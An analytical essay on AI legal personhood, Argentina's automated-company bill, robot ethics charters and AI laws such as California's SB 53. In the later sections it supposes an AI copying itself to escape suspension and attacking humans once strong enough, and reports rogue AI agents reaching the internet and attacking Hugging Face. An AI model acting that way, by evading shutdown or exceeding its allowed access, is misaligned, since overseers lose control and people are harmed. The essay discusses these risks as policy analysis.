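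The bans currently change little for an injured patient. In Idaho she would sue the manufacturer, the hospital and the agency with or without House Bill 720. The statute prevents judges from accepting the novel argument that the robot itself is liable for the accident, but they were unlikely to accept it anyway. The larger limitation is that a statute about AI may not apply to a company that AI runs, because the company is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions. Wyoming has allowed "algorithmically managed" limited liability companies since 2021, so a business in a state with a ban might get much of what personhood offers through ordinary company registration. The Ohio bill would restrict this by keeping AI out of management.

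### What people told researchers in 2020

The public probably supports these bans, although the best-known study of the question is now old. Lima and colleagues recruited 1,270 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked about 11 rights that future AI systems and robots might have. Several were rights an electronic person would need to pay damages: to sue and be sued, to hold assets and to enter contracts. Others were closer to human rights, such as free speech, privacy, pay, life and a nationality, which the researchers included because of Sophia.

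Participants opposed all of the 11 rights except protection from cruel treatment. One argument for that protection, which the robot ethicist Kate Darling had adapted from Kant's view of animals, is that people who are cruel to lifelike robots may become crueller to each other. This argument does not depend on robots feeling anything, so support for the right is not good evidence that participants thought robots could suffer.

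The researchers then gave participants short texts correcting common misconceptions, such as the belief that only humans can hold rights. Attitudes to all ten unpopular rights became significantly more favourable. The most effective text gave examples of non-humans that already hold rights, and views on free speech and copyright moved close to neutral. The researchers also randomly assigned three styles of statement. People supported certain rights more when the statement described what humans should not do to AI than when it said that robots "should have the right" to something.

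Lima and colleagues repeated the experiment with 164 people chosen to resemble the US population and found similar trends. For a simple random sample of this size, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. If the three wordings went to equal groups, only about 55 people saw each, and the margin grows to about 13 points. The sample was large enough to detect strong public support for robot rights, but too small to detect a modest difference between online workers and everyone else.

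The shift in attitudes is also easy to overrate. A few minutes' reading may not change anyone's mind for long, and correcting mistakes that count against a proposal naturally moves people towards it. A text about a patient who recovers €20,000 of a €200,000 loss might have moved participants back. The study shows that first impressions in 2020 were negative and loosely held. Participants also had to imagine the machines they were judging, two years before ChatGPT. People who now talk to AI systems every day might answer differently, in either direction.

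### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, made legal personality a political issue again in 2026, this time for businesses run by software. His government sent Congress a new general companies law on 29 May, which Milei then promoted in the Financial Times under the title "Argentina invites AI to free itself". Futurism reported that he wanted to keep AI unregulated and create a category of "non-human corporations", so that Buenos Aires would become for AI what Amsterdam had been for the age of sail.

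The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), was more moderate than the article. Article 14 uses the term "automated company" for a company of any ordinary type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its normal operation. Such a company must declare this in its articles of association and include "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause.

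Under this draft, the company is a legal person, as companies generally are, but the AI is not. Article 1 still requires one or more persons to contribute to the company and share its losses, but they need not be human. Article 24 allows one single-member company to own another, so an injured person might have to search through several companies before finding one with money.

The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which people govern through software on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. A federal court in California had found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, which would let creditors hold its members personally liable for its debts. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, the Argentine government saw the ruling as a sign that existing law did not suit autonomous entities.

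Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, points out that even a DAO would need a human representative to sign for it and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. But the bill releases the promoter from those obligations once the organisation is properly registered, so a patient injured in the eighth month of operation could not rely on that liability.

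Suppose an automated company with €20,000 operates the lifting robots in a hospital, and one of them drops a patient and causes €200,000 of damage. The patient can recover only €20,000 from the company, because Article 18 limits its shareholders' risk to what they agreed to contribute. She may still have claims against the hospital or the manufacturer, but those could fail if the fault lay in how the company ran the robot. Article 7 makes the public register free to consult but keeps accounts and financial data out of it, so the hospital could not have used it to check whether the company had enough money.

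Her best chance is Article 3, under which a court may look behind a company that somebody used to break the law or frustrate the rights of third parties. She would not have to prove an intention to defraud, so the article helps victims more than the doctrine that Bryson and her co-authors thought unreliable. But under the draft, courts must apply the article restrictively, and it is unclear whether running dangerous machines on €20,000 is enough for it to apply.

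The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the Financial Times on 8 June. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) reports that Harari thought such corporations would presumably have the usual corporate rights, including the right to sue and to donate to political campaigns, and that it was unclear what sanctions could restrain an AI chief executive. Political donations by robots were not a concern in the 2017 dispute.

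Milei replied ten days later in an official statement, Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued mainly that legal personality gives an activity an identifiable pool of assets. In his view, Harari's fears supported the law, because the riskier AI firms are, the more their victims need such a pool. Milei would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection at all.

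Milei's argument compares the automated company with the wrong alternative. If a businessman runs the same software in his own name, a victim with a valid claim can pursue everything he owns, whereas the new company limits the claim to whatever he chose to put into it. The argument works for a program that nobody owns or operates, but Milei's bill requires founders, so it should rarely produce such a program.

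He also thought Harari had contradicted himself by claiming both that nobody can punish an AI and that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for it would be like death. Milei replied that if bankruptcy is death, an AI has more to lose than a human executive and should be more careful. But the model that ran a bankrupt company survives and can be running another one the same afternoon, so bankruptcy is not like death for it. In support of his argument, Milei cited a story by Asimov, whose work had also informed the Korean charter almost two decades earlier, in which a scrupulously honest politician may be a robot.

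Milei argued more convincingly that human managers also look for loopholes, and that a state can dissolve a company or seize its assets. Harari had compared AI corporations with the Dutch East India Company, and Milei objected that the abuses there came from powers the state had delegated, including military force. These points give reason to think that an automated company would remain within reach of the law, but they do not show that it would have enough money to cover its liabilities.

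The bill moved slowly, and *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that the Senate committee resumed its debate in August despite criticism of Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill. On 20 August, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported a retreat. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, announced that a human or legal person would have to be responsible for each automated company. The newspaper concluded that a company with no human participation was no longer possible.

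That may be too optimistic. Bullrich spoke of making "physical" persons responsible, but she also said the board would need at least one legal person competent to control the systems. A second company could fill that role. If it also has €20,000, the patient can recover at most €40,000, and only if the second company is liable to her. Requiring a named human, a minimum level of insurance or liability for the whole corporate group would protect her much better.

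At the end of August, the government was still negotiating changes to the Senate bill to find the votes, according to *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (Beraza, 2026). The bill had not become law by 27 September. Experts were warning that it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (ABC Color, 2026). A separate bill in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación), also covers automated companies and DAOs, and includes "human responsibility" in its title.

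If the Argentine bill passes, other countries will probably have to deal with the automated companies formed under it. Chesterman expects that if one country gave AI systems legal personality, others would likely recognise it. Recognition should be even easier for an Argentine automated company, since foreign courts already deal with Argentine companies. It is unclear whether Idaho's ban would stop such a company from doing business in the state.

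### The scholarly dispute in 2026

Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Much of his reasoning repeats critics' objections from 2017 and 2018 that AI systems are unlike companies and that manufacturers could direct victims to a defendant with no assets. He prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security, and points out that programs already make contracts without being legal persons. If an algorithm makes a mistake, the law holds its user to it, much as it holds people to their own written errors.

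He would accept companies built around AI systems if any limit on liability were transparent and subject to ordinary company law. Argentina's draft only partly meets that condition, because the public can tell from a company's name that it is automated but can't tell from the register whether it can pay.

Some supporters of a limited status look to Roman law, in which a slave was not a legal person but could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. Chesterman finds it odd to argue for AI's legal standing from the law of slavery. The comparison also has a practical drawback, similar to that of the robot with €20,000, because creditors could generally recover from the master only up to the value of the fund.

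The newer part of the dispute is about whether some future AI might deserve rights for its own sake. The European Parliament proposed personhood only as a practical way to compensate victims. Chesterman thinks moral grounds for personhood are not yet sufficient either, and warns against what the legal scholar Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart call the android fallacy, the temptation to treat a machine that behaves socially as a moral agent.

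Lawrence Solum discussed machine consciousness in 1992, and Tony Prescott raised the possibility of suffering machines when he criticised the British principles. The question has become more pressing because people now converse with software that can describe feelings. Ohio's bill would settle it by declaration. A legislature that took the possibility of machine consciousness seriously would need a test for it. Fluent conversation is a poor test, because a system that has learned from human writing will describe pain in human words whether or not it feels any.

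Copying makes rights of this kind much harder to administer, and human law has never needed a rule for it because people cannot be duplicated. Chopra and White had already asked whether a swarm of identical programs was one person or many, but they were writing about contracts, where a register might provide an answer. If each copy had a right to continued existence, anybody with enough computers could create a million right-holders, and erasing them might be unlawful. If all the copies counted as one person, deleting all but one might violate nobody's rights, but one copy's crime could then lead to the suspension of all the others.

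The sharpest disagreement is over human control. In 2017 members of the European Parliament asked for kill switches in robots as well as a study of electronic persons. They saw no conflict between the two, since a legal status for paying damages does not include a right to stay switched on, as a right to life would. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) names the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Harari, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark as prominent opponents who fear that rights would stop humans from shutting down a dangerous system.

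They reply that the opponents have confused an off-switch with a kill switch. A kill switch deletes a system permanently, which might violate the rights of an AI that the law recognised as a natural person. An off-switch suspends the system and stores its numerical weights and current state, so that somebody can restart it later. They argue that American courts already balance one person's rights against another's, that people who endanger others can lose their liberty under fair procedures, and that a mandatory off-switch with regular safety reviews would be consistent with these principles. They do not propose rights for today's systems or recommend building systems that would deserve them, and they regard a ban on such development as a possible first choice.

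This is legally persuasive, since a right to life has never prevented a state from detaining someone dangerous. The practical difficulties are larger. A human suspect stays in the cell while lawyers argue, but an AI given an hour's notice of its suspension might use the hour to copy itself elsewhere, so the suspension would have to come before the hearing. Suspension must also be reversible in practice. If the reviewers never consider a system safe enough to restart, and somebody has to pay for its storage indefinitely, an off-switch differs little from a kill switch.

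Alexander and Simon go further and suggest that rights could make control easier, because completing some paperwork to switch off a cooperative system may be safer than fighting a hostile one. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a related argument for more limited economic rights. They argue that an AI has little to lose by resisting if humans can delete it at will, but that being able to own property and enforce contracts would give it a reason to avoid conflict.

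Suppose humans and an AI can each either attack the other or leave it alone, with invented payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 2. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 3 and the victim 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although both would have preferred 2. Enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, which might raise the value of peace to 5 each. Neither side would then gain by attacking a peaceful partner, because 3 is less than 5.

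Peace still depends on each side trusting the other, because a side that expects an attack gets 1 if it attacks too and 0 if it doesn't. And if the AI becomes so strong that a successful attack is worth 8 to it, it gains more by attacking than by trading, which is worth 5. The argument therefore works best for AI systems that are about as powerful as the humans they deal with and that want things money can buy. Alexander and Simon think economic rights may not be enough when survival is at stake, so they consider the stronger rights of natural persons.

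The 2017 argument for electronic personhood was that robots might injure people and leave nobody to compensate them. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights might give an AI a reason not to injure people. This would be a stronger reason for legal personality than convenience in court, but it depends on predictions about systems whose motives nobody can yet verify. It also doesn't address injuries caused by mechanical faults, such as a robot's faulty grip hurting a patient.

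## Why the proposals stalled: testing the explanations

The Korean charter and the European idea of electronic persons seem to have failed for different reasons. The household robots that Korean officials expected did not arrive on time, and no law required ministers to issue a charter in the meantime. European officials decided they could compensate victims by changing existing law. Other popular explanations, such as the wish to promote industry and the stigma of science fiction, explain less than they appear to.

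### Forecasts and sales

In 2006 South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication expected robots to be in every household between 2015 and 2020, according to a New York Times article quoted on the blog Korea Information Society (2008). An article excerpted by Econlib (2006) gave an earlier target of 2013, as did an Agence France-Presse report on the charter in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Officials also planned to trial five types of wheeled robot, priced at $1,000 to $2,000, in 1,000 homes and 40 kindergartens, according to United Press International's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006).

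South Korea had about 21 million households in 2020. People worldwide bought close to 20 million consumer robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*. If sales had been that high in each of the five years to 2020, which is a generous assumption, the total would have been about 100 million. Korean households, about 1% of the world's, would have had to buy a fifth of those robots to fulfil the forecast. Even if they had bought robots at ten times the world average rate, only about half would have owned one.

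Sales have risen since. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that almost 34.2 million consumer robots were sold in 2025, an increase of 37%. That growth rate implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, not 20 million, but the federation surveys a different sample of suppliers each year and strongly discourages comparisons between its reports. If robots last five years and people had bought 34.2 million each year, the world would now have about 170 million, or roughly one for every 13 households. Korean ownership is probably above average, but it would have to be 13 times the average to reach one robot per home.

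The commerce ministry, which later announced the charter, was even more optimistic about revenue. According to the Korea Herald (2003), the ministry estimated that the market for service robots would reach $70 billion in 2010, while the international federation expected $24.3 billion. In 2008 the market for robots of all kinds was worth $9.4 billion, about a third of it from service robots, according to AZoRobotics. The service market would have had to grow more than twentyfold in two years to reach the ministry's estimate.

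Most of the consumer robots people have bought clean floors or do similar chores, and their owners have little use for a charter about respecting robots as friends. Suppliers sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, for commercial and professional work, and many current uses still need a human to operate the robot remotely.

The late arrival of household robots explains the lack of urgency, but it does not fully explain why the Korean charter was never finished. In 2007 a manager at the Korean manufacturers' association told Agence France-Presse about a deal to supply 8,000 networked robots to a chain of nursery schools over several years. Robots that play with small children and help with security raise questions about recordings, which the drafters could have answered. Japan's economy ministry finished its safety guidelines the same year, even though it had no household helpers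 to regulate either. When delivery robots later reached Korean pavements, the legislature passed rules for them, but the charter remained a draft.

The delay in developing fully autonomous machines is a worse explanation for why the electronic personhood proposal stalled. The EU's expert group advised against the status even for such machines, so their arrival would not have changed its advice.

### Discretion and industrial policy

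Officials could easily drop the proposals because they had no duty to act, but they still needed a reason to prefer dropping them. Under Article 18 of the Robots Act, Korean ministers "may" issue a charter, and the European Commission could turn down the Parliament's request if it gave reasons. Yet the fourteen British experts wrote a document that nobody had asked for, and the Commission proposed a new product liability directive even though it had discretion there too.

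The Korean ministry regarded the charter as part of its industrial policy, so that policy is unlikely to be why the charter stalled. Shim Hak-bong, who ran the ministry's robot division, told Agence France-Presse that the charter "reflects our determination to secure the upper hand" in service robots. The manufacturers' association did not oppose the charter, but its manager, Min Young-gi, said the industry needed "practical guidelines, not a broad, non-binding declaration". This suggests that the charter suffered less from opposition than from a lack of strong supporters. Engineers could build robots to the ministry's technical standards, but the charter offered manufacturers little except good publicity.

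Japan is again evidence against the idea that promoting industry prevents rule-making, since its economy ministry wanted a robot market as much as Korea's did. In Europe, the wish to spare companies is a good explanation for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission announced in a programme promising fewer burdens for business. It is a poor explanation for the rejection of electronic personhood, because a manufacturer could have profited from a robot that absorbed its liability, so a Commission concerned only with industry might have welcomed the idea.

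### Science fiction, existing law and the turn to software

Science fiction hurt the Korean charter by adding unanswerable questions to the agenda. The draft contained Asimov's laws and talk of friendship, and the New York Sun thought the charter was "sure to delight science-fiction fans". The topics that Agence France-Presse listed were more familiar from product regulation: human control of robots, illegal use, protection of the data robots acquire, and a way to identify and trace each machine. Participants in the 2008 workshop did not laugh at the draft's more speculative side, and took it so seriously that they wanted society to agree on whether a robot was a new species before the government went ahead.

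The association with science fiction made the proposal less credible in Europe. Opponents in the Parliament dismissed electronic persons as science fiction, and the signatories of the 2018 open letter made a similar complaint. But the British principles began as a correction of Asimov's laws and ended up in a national standard, so a fictional starting point does little harm if the drafters turn it into duties for real people.

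The best single explanation for the European outcome is that existing law could be adapted instead. When critics made this argument in 2018, however, the new product liability rules were still six years away. The failed AI Liability Directive would also have adapted existing law, so a more modest proposal was not guaranteed to succeed. The explanation hardly applies to the Korean charter, which was mostly about conduct and had no compensation scheme that ordinary liability law could have replaced.

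Attention did move from robots to software. Hwang and Park list six Korean charters from 2018 and 2019, and none is about robots in general. The pattern was similar elsewhere. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide in 2019 and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Hwang and Park counted 117 in 2020, but they drew on more than one inventory, so the difference does not measure one year's growth.

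By then a robot charter would have been one more text among many, which helps explain why the 2018 campaign to revive it failed. This cannot explain the original delay, because the ministry postponed the charter in 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Interest in legal personality also continued after the turn to software, as Argentina's bill on automated companies shows.

Robots were already hard to separate from software in 2006. In the Korean household trial, most of the processing was to happen over the internet, where the ministry could monitor the robots and check for bugs. Anyone drafting a code for those robots had reason to ask about the remote software and who could see the data.

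### Making rules before the effects are known

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, habits and investments depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised regulators to prefer decisions that they could recognise as mistaken and correct cheaply, rather than simply acting early or waiting for proof.

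Suppose a manufacturer plans to build 10,000 lifting robots, and its engineers see a 10% chance that the arms will need a safety latch. Fitting latches in the factory costs €1,000 per robot, or €10 million. Adding them later to robots with no room for them costs €6,000 per robot, or €60 million. Waiting therefore costs €6 million on average, which is less than fitting latches at once, but it carries a 10% risk of a €60 million bill that the manufacturer would fight hard to avoid. If the engineers instead build in a mounting point for €100 per robot, they spend €1 million now and have a 10% chance of spending €10 million on latches later, an average total of €2 million. The repair would then be affordable, though some patients might still be injured before anyone discovered the problem.

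The American political scientist David Guston developed a different response, anticipatory governance, mainly through work on nanotechnology. In a 2014 article he described it as a capacity, spread across society, to manage new technologies while that is still possible. Its three parts are foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means considering several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Engagement means involving the public before opinions become fixed, and integration means having social scientists and ethicists work alongside engineers.

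In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out a related framework called responsible innovation. They asked researchers and funders to anticipate consequences, reflect on their own assumptions, include other people and, most demanding of all, change course in response. Their main example was a British experiment that would have pumped water up a one-kilometre hose hanging from a balloon, as a step towards cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. The funders made the test conditional on a review by an independent panel, which wanted more work on the technique's possible uses and on public opinion. The funders postponed the test, and the researchers later abandoned it.

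Applied to the two main cases, these ideas would probably have led to advice of the following kind.

| | South Korea in 2007 | European Parliament in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Collingridge | Require incident logs and replaceable safety parts, and write detailed rules once the trial homes have produced data | Begin with insurance, whose terms can change every year, before creating legal persons that own property |
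| Guston | Plan for floor cleaners, nursery robots and software without a body, and put ethicists in the engineering teams | Work through accidents with patients, nurses and insurers, including accidents caused by software alone |
| Stilgoe and colleagues | Review each trial before paying for the next one | Try a compensation fund for one type of robot, and decide beforehand which results would end it |

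Korea was well placed to follow the advice in the last row because the government had put about $108 million a year into the robot industry since 2004, according to Agence France-Presse. A ministry that pays for a trial can set conditions on it, even if no statute requires a charter.

All this advice benefits from hindsight, and supporters of public engagement may underestimate the delay it can cause. The call for social agreement at the 2008 workshop permanently stalled the Korean charter, and officials who want to delay can always ask for another consultation. Collingridge's advice seems the most useful here, because it allows a ministry to start with an incident log while philosophers continue their debate.

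### Whether codes change conduct

Even if Korea had issued its charter, engineers might have ignored it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, intends its code to be a basis for ethical decisions.

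The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked each to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told roughly half that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and showed them a short version of it. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, on subjects such as collecting user data and reporting a problem, and either chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between participants who saw the code and those who didn't, among students or professionals.

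The result is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the margin of error on a difference is about 19 percentage points, so if the code had changed the mind of one developer in ten, the effect would probably have gone undetected. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others. Alone, that gap would be statistically significant. But with 11 separate tests, there is a 43% chance that at least one will appear significant by luck, so the researchers were right to correct for this.

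In other dilemmas, the code could have improved few answers. Only one of the 63 students, with or without the code, said they would take confidential car data home. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. It also measured what people said they would do in an invented company, where acting honestly had no drawbacks for them.

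News stories may work better than codes. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. However, the researchers did not randomly assign this knowledge, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff concluded from the experiment that codes have almost no effect, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. McNamara and colleagues themselves cite several studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and some that found no effect.

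Later work suggests that procedures and laws influence developers more than principles do. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, had developers use a step-by-step method from business ethics. Although the developers had not chosen the method, they showed more responsibility in their projects. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports that regulation made developers consider ethical issues, while the academic debate about principles seemed not to have reached them. Neither finding shows that the resulting products were safer.

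Companies' own promises have a mixed record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made from 2023 onwards. The researchers checked each company on 30 specific points, using documents it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so some of these companies may have kept good security measures secret. The White House had set up no way to check whether companies kept their commitments, and the Korean draft also lacked a way to check compliance.

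Some developers now write rules for the machines themselves. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) examined 40,079 files of instructions for AI coding agents, which are programs that write and change software. The ethical content consisted of concrete rules, mostly for the benefit of developers and others involved in a project rather than the wider public. Chapter 4 of the Korean draft also gave duties to machines, but the robots of 2007 could not have read them, as coding agents now can. Whether the agents follow their rules remains untested.

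### Germany's driving rules and California's AI law

Two sets of early principles did lead to binding rules. Germany's transport minister set up an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016, and in June 2017 it published 20 rules. One forbids a car in an unavoidable accident from choosing between people by age, sex or other personal features. Parliament had already passed a first law on automated driving that spring, so the commission's report came too late to shape it. But a 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act, which allows driverless vehicles in approved areas, requires their accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority and, like the commission's rule, forbids them from weighing lives by personal characteristics.

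An inspector can check that rule, at least in part, by finding out whether the software uses a person's age, but nobody could inspect a robot's friendship in the same way. The German law also makes the Federal Motor Transport Authority responsible for approving vehicles and requires a human technical supervisor who can deactivate a vehicle remotely. Victims were already well protected, because the keeper of a car is strictly liable and must have insurance. For automated driving, the limit on that liability for injuries is €10 million per accident, twice the usual amount.

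German legislators also wrote rules for self-driving cars before the cars were on sale. In 2017 Audi announced a car that would drive itself in traffic jams, but it never activated the system for customers. Legislators could still write usable rules because they knew what the vehicles were supposed to do and on which roads.

California began with safety frameworks that companies had written voluntarily. Twelve developers of advanced AI published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, describing how they would test for catastrophic risks and what they would do if they found them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish and implement such a framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI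 laws, adds that the state's Office of Emergency Services must set up a way to report critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

| | Product at the time | Authority in charge | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean charter | Household helpers, hardly on sale | Industry ministry, with no duty to issue it | None |
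| Electronic persons | Highly autonomous robots, "in the long run" | None named for the status | Damages from the robot's own assets, source unspecified |
| German driving law | Cars in road tests | Federal Motor Transport Authority | Loss of approval |
| California's SB 53 | AI models in wide use | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |

Both successful cases had a known product, a named authority and a sanction, so it is impossible to tell from them which mattered most. Penalties may be the least necessary for survival, since the British robot standard has lasted ten years without any. A product near the market is not enough to make an ethics code binding. Korea's guidelines for self-driving cars stayed voluntary even though the cars were months from sale, and the legislature put its binding rules in a separate act. California had a further advantage because the companies it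 wanted to regulate had already written the documents, and it is easier to hold companies to commitments they have already made than to impose new ones.

The weakness of this approach is that a company can rewrite its promise. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks. For 64% of the changes that mattered, a reader could not fully identify the change from the company's own account of the revision. The figure was 30% when even a vague mention counted. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu adjudicated only part of it, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. California requires a company to publish a materially changed framework and justify the change within 30 days, but not to list each commitment it has altered. Zhu proposes adding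 that duty, which would require very little extra work from companies.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, make a case for SB 53 that closely resembles Collingridge's reasoning. Acting too soon may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed, so the law makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use later. Legislators soon had evidence from an attack in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, whose author, Scott Wiener, now calls the narrower scope a mistake.

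California sued OpenAI anyway, as its Attorney General announced on 15 November in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than any robot charter.
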